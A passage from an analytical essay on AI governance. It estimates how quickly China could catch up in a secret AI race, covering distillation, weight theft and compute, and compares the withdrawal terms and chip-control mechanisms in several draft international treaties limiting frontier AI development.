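A roughly constant lag means that Chinese developers have been advancing about as fast as American ones, so k has been close to 1 despite the difference in compute. On the British cyber tests, the lag fell from between six and ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven months in July 2026. If that change took about a year, the midpoints imply that the followers covered 14.5 months of the frontier's progress in 12 months, a k of about 1.2. CAISI, however, saw the gap widening, which would put k below 1. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* countered that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, and suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda.

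None of these values measures how fast China would advance in a secret race, because some of its speed comes from the leader. The best-documented route is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into mainstream industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

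In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said this approach appeals to developers short of compute because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it. By 2026 researchers were also copying how models plan work. A team from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such tasks.

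Sources disagree on how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that analysts see other explanations, including greater efficiency. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, expected the gap would be bigger without distillation, according to a TIME article reposted by SemiWiki. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also cited smuggled Nvidia chips as a factor.

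The official has an interest in blaming distillation, and people close to Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down. Neither side disputes that the technique cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, or that developers who use it still need advanced chips. Much of the work Reuters found was aimed at making small, cheap models for industry, which does little to improve the most advanced models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

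In a simple model with invented numbers, a follower's own research moves it at 65% of the leader's speed, and copying adds 5 percentage points for each month it is behind. At a lag of seven months, the follower matches the leader's speed and the lag stays constant. If an exit then gives the leader another six months, the lag grows to 13 months. The follower now has more to copy, so it moves at first at 1.3 times the leader's speed, and half of the added lead is gone after about 14 months. The lag never falls below the original seven months, so copying can undo much of a head start without putting the follower ahead.

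### What secrecy would change

A state that left a treaty to win a race would probably stop selling its best models abroad and stop publishing how it made them. In the same example, a follower that could no longer copy would slow to 65% of the leader's speed, and its lag would grow from 13 months to about 17 over the next year. The k of 1.0 or 1.2 was measured while anyone could buy access to American models, so it is probably too high for a Chinese counter-sprint against a secretive United States.

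Secrecy has drawbacks for the leader. Wang pointed out that revenue lets American labs attract many of the world's best engineers, including Chinese ones, and a lab that withheld its strongest models would earn less. If it sold them only at home, customers could still pass outputs abroad.

Followers can also keep up by using published research, and sometimes they need only learn that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.3 on the Epoch index against 136.6 for o1-mini, and published the method it had used. In a secret race, a follower might not find out that such a technique existed. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, while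 models without the technique have advanced by 6. A follower that missed a discovery of that size would have a k of about 0.43.

Theft becomes more valuable as the other ways of catching up are closed off. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and a spy who copied them would immediately give the follower the leader's current capability. In the formula, theft removes the whole gap on that day but leaves k unchanged. A follower that advanced at 65% of the leader's speed would be about four months behind again after a year, unless it stole newer weights. It would also need enough chips to run the stolen model.

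The Soviet atomic programme is a precedent for catching up through theft. Spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. They still had to produce the plutonium themselves, and they already had a strong programme. Stolen AI model weights would save a follower more work than the bomb design saved the Soviets, because the weights are the finished product. But the weights might become outdated within months, whereas the bomb design stayed useful for years.

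### After years under a treaty

All these gaps were measured without treaty limits, and a treaty would change them before any state left it. A compute cap would stop the leader from using more compute while the laggard caught up to the same cap. If American developers had to stop, a seven-month gap in trained models could disappear in well under a year, particularly if Chinese developers could still copy from them. The first mover's original lead, g, might then be close to zero, and who was ahead would depend on the delay, d.

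The cap would not affect differences in hardware. In 100 days, a data centre with 100,000 chips, of the kind described at the start, could train a model with 35 times the operations allowed by a cap of 10^25. A rival with a seventh as many chips would need 700 days for the same run. Two parties with equally good models when the treaty ended could therefore have very different ones a year later.

The delay would depend largely on what had happened to the chips. Chips that companies had kept using for smaller models would be ready at once, while those the treaty had left idle would still work but might be several generations old. A treaty that gathered chips into a few monitored sites would favour whichever state hosted those sites, since it could seize the chips on leaving. Its rivals would then face the full four to twelve months of construction, or longer if chip factories had cut production.

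Research would also continue under a compute cap, since developers could still improve algorithms and, as Finke noted, training data. A follower would therefore lose less by waiting than the formula implies. If capped research moved at 30% of sprint speed, a follower that waited six months would lose about four months of progress.

Such research could also create a hidden lead. Suppose one party doubled the efficiency of its algorithms every 12 months and another every 18, and both kept the results secret. After three years, the first would get eight times as much from each operation as it did at the start, and the second four times as much. The second would need another 18 months to reach eight times. If the treaty also limited research, this gap would be smaller, but a follower would have fewer published ideas to learn from.

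Engineers might also move to other work while research was stalled. After five years away, they would have to relearn how to run very large training jobs, and some would not come back. This would slow every party, but the first state to leave would know its exit date in advance and could quietly rehire before then. If rebuilding a team took six months, a state that followed it out of the treaty on the same day could still be six months behind.

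### Which states could sprint at all

Only the United States and China are clearly capable parties today. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes them as far ahead of everyone else. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models, reports that the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models by August 2026. The database does not cover every country's computers, but a state that trained frontier models would probably appear in it.

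France and Britain come closest among the rest. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released a model that scored 134.9 on the Epoch index, with a wide margin of error. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored higher eight months earlier. By that measure France was not much further behind than China often is, so skill may be less of an obstacle than compute. Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind, but the company belongs to an American parent and relies on its chips, so in a crisis Britain might have the researchers but lack the hardware they need.

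In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group expects middle powers to struggle to make credible bids for technological independence, and sees more promise in coalitions. European states that pooled their money, electricity and researchers, perhaps with Japan and South Korea, might become a third capable party. They would need years of preparation, American or Taiwanese chips, and agreement among several governments about whether to race, so they seem unable to mount a rival sprint within months of an exit.

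A treaty could let more states catch up, because the lower its cap, the less hardware a state needs to match the leaders. Finke imagined a state outside the treaty that had been well behind, then acquired enough chips for one training run at the limit and so roughly matched the leading members. Such a state could exceed the cap, but it could not keep up for long with a rival that had many times its compute. After some years of a low cap, several states might therefore be able to start a sprint, but only the United States and China could sustain one.

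## Draft AI agreements: terms meant to stop exits from spreading

If the United States and China are the only states that could sustain a sprint, an AI treaty's exit terms mainly have to influence those two. Negotiators can choose how long a departing state must wait, what happens to its chips and how the other states may respond. Published proposals differ widely on these terms.

### Exit terms in three proposals

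The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and move every cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into monitored sites. They warned that if one country left the agreement to race to superintelligence, "others might follow", so it needed barriers to withdrawal.

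These barriers are in Article XV. A party may leave under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, but it must give 12 months' notice and use that time to help the others ensure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory, under control approved by the coalition's Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still face what the draft calls Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Other states would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

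A state that obeyed Article XV could leave the treaty in protest but could not quickly advance its AI development. If it kept one cluster of 16 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, it would need about five years to reach even the treaty's cap. Its rivals would therefore have little reason to leave too, and less reason to attack it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists orderly withdrawal among the draft's ways of averting war.

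However, a state that wants to race will probably keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that gave notice and kept its chips would be breaking the treaty, and the others could find out months before its exit took effect. But under the Vienna Convention, a party may suspend its duties if another's serious breach radically changes every party's position. A leaver that ignored strict exit terms could therefore give its rivals a legal ground to start racing before the 12 months were up.

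The draft also works poorly against its two most important members, the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If either gave notice, it could veto any plan for where its chips should go. If both did, no council member would be left to take custody of their chips. A treaty also cannot bind a state that has left, so although members promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, a former member could treat one, such as an air strike, as an act of war.

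An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), requires much less of a state that leaves. The state must give six months' notice and explain which events have endangered its interests, but it can keep all its chips.

Finke proposed a notice period of only four months because he was worried that a state outside the treaty might catch up. Four months is the fastest build time so far for a frontier data centre, so a party that gave notice when the outsider began building would be free of the treaty by the time training could start there. Under a 12-month rule, the party might still be bound for eight months while the outsider trained. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86 agreements that Finke cited. If the parties could monitor chips worldwide, they would get earlier warning and could accept a longer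 period.

If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. He cited the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. But the naval treaty bound its members for about 14 years and then let any of them end it, so it is better evidence for a long minimum term than for a permanent commitment. Even without an exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. Finke thought this could apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He also warned that parties are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

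| Proposal | Notice | What happens to the leaver's chips | After the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 6 months | It keeps them | No special terms |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | It gives up or disables its large clusters | Still exposed to sanctions, sabotage and force |
| Finke | 4 months, or no exit clause | It keeps them | No special terms |

### What a notice period does

A notice period gives the other parties time to leave on nearly the same day, which can remove most of the gain from leaving first. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered a party that values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and has a 75% chance of winning if it defects first. If staying is worth 1 and losing and disaster are both worth 0, leaving is worth 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125, multiplied by the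 chance of avoiding disaster. The party should then stay if it thinks the risk of disaster is above about 11%. If notice lets its rival start at the same time, its chance of winning falls to 50% and leaving is worth at most 0.75, so it should stay even if it sees no risk of disaster.

How much notice other states need depends on their hardware. Four months is enough for a rival whose chips are already running in suitable data centres. With four months' notice, a rival that needed a year to build a large site would start eight months late. Notice of 12 months would let it start on time, provided the treaty allowed it to build while still bound by the cap.

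Even a short delay between one state's release and its rivals' could matter if software had advanced during the treaty. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by using all the software techniques that an agreement had banned. In the extreme case, a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. A rival that gave notice a week after the first state would then be released too late. Negotiators could solve this by releasing every party on the day the first state's withdrawal takes effect, much as Japan's notice ended the naval treaty for all five powers.

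But that would strengthen the other effect of notice, setting a common starting date for a race. Each capable party would know when its rivals could begin and could spend the months before then hiring engineers, building data centres and preparing training runs. Finke saw the same problem with treaties that expire on a fixed date, since developers who do not expect a renewal can use the remaining time to prepare. The rivals would also be close together on the starting date, which in most race models leaves them little room for caution.

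Requiring notice could also spread exits to governments that do not want to race. Each week a government waits to give its own notice could put it another week behind, while giving notice has few drawbacks. A cautious government might therefore give notice just to keep its options open. The first state would then see its rivals preparing to leave and would find it harder to change its mind.

One remedy would be to make later notices of withdrawal conditional on the first. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect, and a treaty could add that all later notices lapse if the first state does so. The other states could then protect themselves without committing to leave, and the first state could stop all the exits by staying. Neither Miotti's draft nor Article XV includes such a rule. Article XV deals with the common starting date by using the notice period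 to remove the departing state's chips, which works only if that state cooperates.

### Shared control of chips

Technical controls could slow a state that left the treaty and did not cooperate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences in the form of cryptographic keys, each of which unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much, it shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a treaty body could issue the licences. Scher and colleagues offered a stricter option for parties worried about withdrawals, in which new chips would need continuing approval from several states. If one state left, the others could stop approving its chips.

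This would keep a state from being able to race ahead as soon as it announced its exit. Aarne and Petrie examined a related system in which chips enforce common rules and accept changes only if all or most member states sign them. No state could abandon the rules overnight, which would help prevent what they called a "sudden, catastrophic unravelling" of the agreement. A state with its own chip industry could still leave gradually by making unrestricted chips, but the others would have time to react. Members could also divide the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone.

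The controls become dangerous if they fail for only one side. A state that secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign any change to the rules, leaving its rivals' chips locked while it raced. Under an agreement that relied on verification alone, the rivals could stop complying as soon as they detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore thought verification alone would probably be more stable, as long as it dealt with the underlying risks. Locked chips make it harder for other states to follow an exit, but the prospect that they will follow is part of what deters the first state from leaving.

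Scher and colleagues also mentioned kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would carry a similar risk. A state planning to leave could use its switch first, so each side might fear losing its chips if it waited.

Another option is to put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware if its owner left the agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, uses a related idea. The parties place or design large data centres so that the parties can disable or destroy them if the deal collapses, which the blog commentary *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This threat would deter a state that needed those data centres, but not one that had secretly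 built others. A host country would also need enough protection to refuse a great power that wanted its chips back.

None of this verification technology is ready for use between rival governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges that most of the methods it reviews would take years to develop. It says one kind of secure processor might take less than two years to design and test, and that engineers could then fit it to existing chips. But these devices would have to withstand tampering by the governments that own them, which is much harder than protecting a commercial product from thieves.

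### Keeping the limits without the leaver

The remaining members could also keep the treaty's limits and work together to try to hold back the leaver. This is meant to preserve their reason to stay even after one member abandons restraint. MIRI argued that its agreement could work without universal membership because the coalition would control the supply of advanced chips. American companies design most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The coalition would deny outsiders chips and chipmaking equipment and ban imports of their AI services. Members could use its monitored computing clusters for permitted purposes.

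That could be enough for the coalition to hold together against a middle power that had few chips and depended on imports. If China left, the coalition could cut off its access to the best foreign chips, but China would still have its existing stock and its own production. Old chips fail or become obsolete, as MIRI pointed out, but probably too slowly to stop a sprint lasting a year or two. If the United States left, the coalition would lose most of the companies that design the chips, and China would be its only capable party.

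Much depends on the two leading powers, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both paused without enforcement elsewhere, they thought another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Once either power had left to race, asking the other to keep its limits would be close to asking it to pause alone. MIRI conceded that states with their own hardware might "abandon compliance with the agreement and join the race instead" if they were unsure they could stop a rival's project.

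### Matching only what the leaver does

The remaining members could instead relax their limits in steps, going no further than the leaver had gone. The naval escalator clause worked roughly like this in 1938. If a leaver trained a model with three times the compute that the cap allowed, the others could raise their own cap threefold. This would keep one state's sprint from setting off an all-out race. Unlike the harshest trigger strategies, it would also keep a limit in force that the leaver could later accept again.

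No published draft sets out such a response in detail. Finke would raise the compute limit gradually, but only as conditions for safer development were met, such as progress in safety research. Scher and colleagues' draft comes closer by letting the head of the coalition's technical body change important thresholds at once in an emergency. The change would last up to 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it for longer. MIRI presented this as a way to respond to technical advances, including those outside the coalition. The rule could also let members raise their cap after an exit, though allowing larger training runs would go against the draft's purpose.

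Speed is the main difficulty. If the cap were 10^25 operations, the 100,000-chip data centre from the earlier example would perform about ten times that many in 30 days and about 21 times in 60. If the members measured the leaver's progress after a month and then took another month to match it with a similar data centre, the leaver would have reached about 21 times the cap by the time they reached ten.

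The members would also have to know what the leaver was doing after inspectors had left. A training run is even harder to measure from outside than the Japanese battleships that the naval powers underestimated, and its size would not reveal gains from better algorithms. If members suspected they were seeing only part of the leaver's programme, they would probably want to go beyond the permitted step. A stepwise response therefore works better against a limited breach, such as one oversized training run that the leaver lets others inspect, than against a secret rush to build more advanced AI.

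### A way back into the treaty

Letting a state rejoin is meant to keep one exit from leading to a permanent race. States do sometimes return, as the United States did to the Paris Agreement. Miotti's draft has no special clause for former members, but it remains open to new ones and binds each from the 30th day after it files its papers. A state that had left could presumably rejoin the same way.

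A state could leave the treaty, spend 100 days training a model with 35 times the permitted compute, and apply to rejoin once the model was finished. If the treaty let it keep the model, the cap would protect its lead over the other members. If they raised the cap so that everyone could catch up, its exit would have loosened the limits.

The members could require a returning state to delete its model, but they could not be sure that it had. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single portable drive. They could more easily check whether the state was running the model at scale, because that would need many chips. The state might therefore have to accept stricter monitoring of its chips. It might also have to share its safety findings and go without a vote for a period. The terms would have to be harsh enough to discourage other states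 from leaving, but still better for the returning state than continuing to race. A state that was winning the race might reject any terms that its rivals could accept.

### Would great powers accept such terms?

Many critics doubt that a great power would sign any binding limit on AI, let alone one that took away its chips if it left. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued that states cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. They expected rivals to use any American restraint to catch up or pull ahead, and thought the United States would be foolish to restrict itself. They also doubted that governments and companies would allow the close access to models and code that inspectors would need.

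Aarne and Petrie saw a similar problem with shared chip controls. Many important states might find such an agreement unacceptable if there were even a possibility that another state could unlock its own chips while theirs stayed locked.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged that their agreement would give up the American lead and that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign it. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the agreement, Scher (2025) called political will the most obvious missing piece. MIRI replied that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly changes their minds. It proposed starting with smaller steps, such as shared information about chips and advance notice of large training runs.

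The drafters say that guarding against cheating would not require trust, because the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence agencies as well as the coalition's inspectors. Scher and colleagues also argued that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade leaders to accept the downsides. A government that believed this would have little interest in racing, and might welcome strict exit terms because they would bind its rivals too.

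These replies do more to explain why a frightened government might sign than why a later one would comply. A state is most likely to leave after it stops believing that racing is so dangerous, perhaps because of an election or a breakthrough in safety research, or after it comes to fear a rival more than the technology. Article XV would then require it to hand over its chips for a reason it no longer accepted. Controls already built into the chips would not depend on its agreement in the same way, but it would have had to accept them years earlier, knowing that a rival might one day use them against it.
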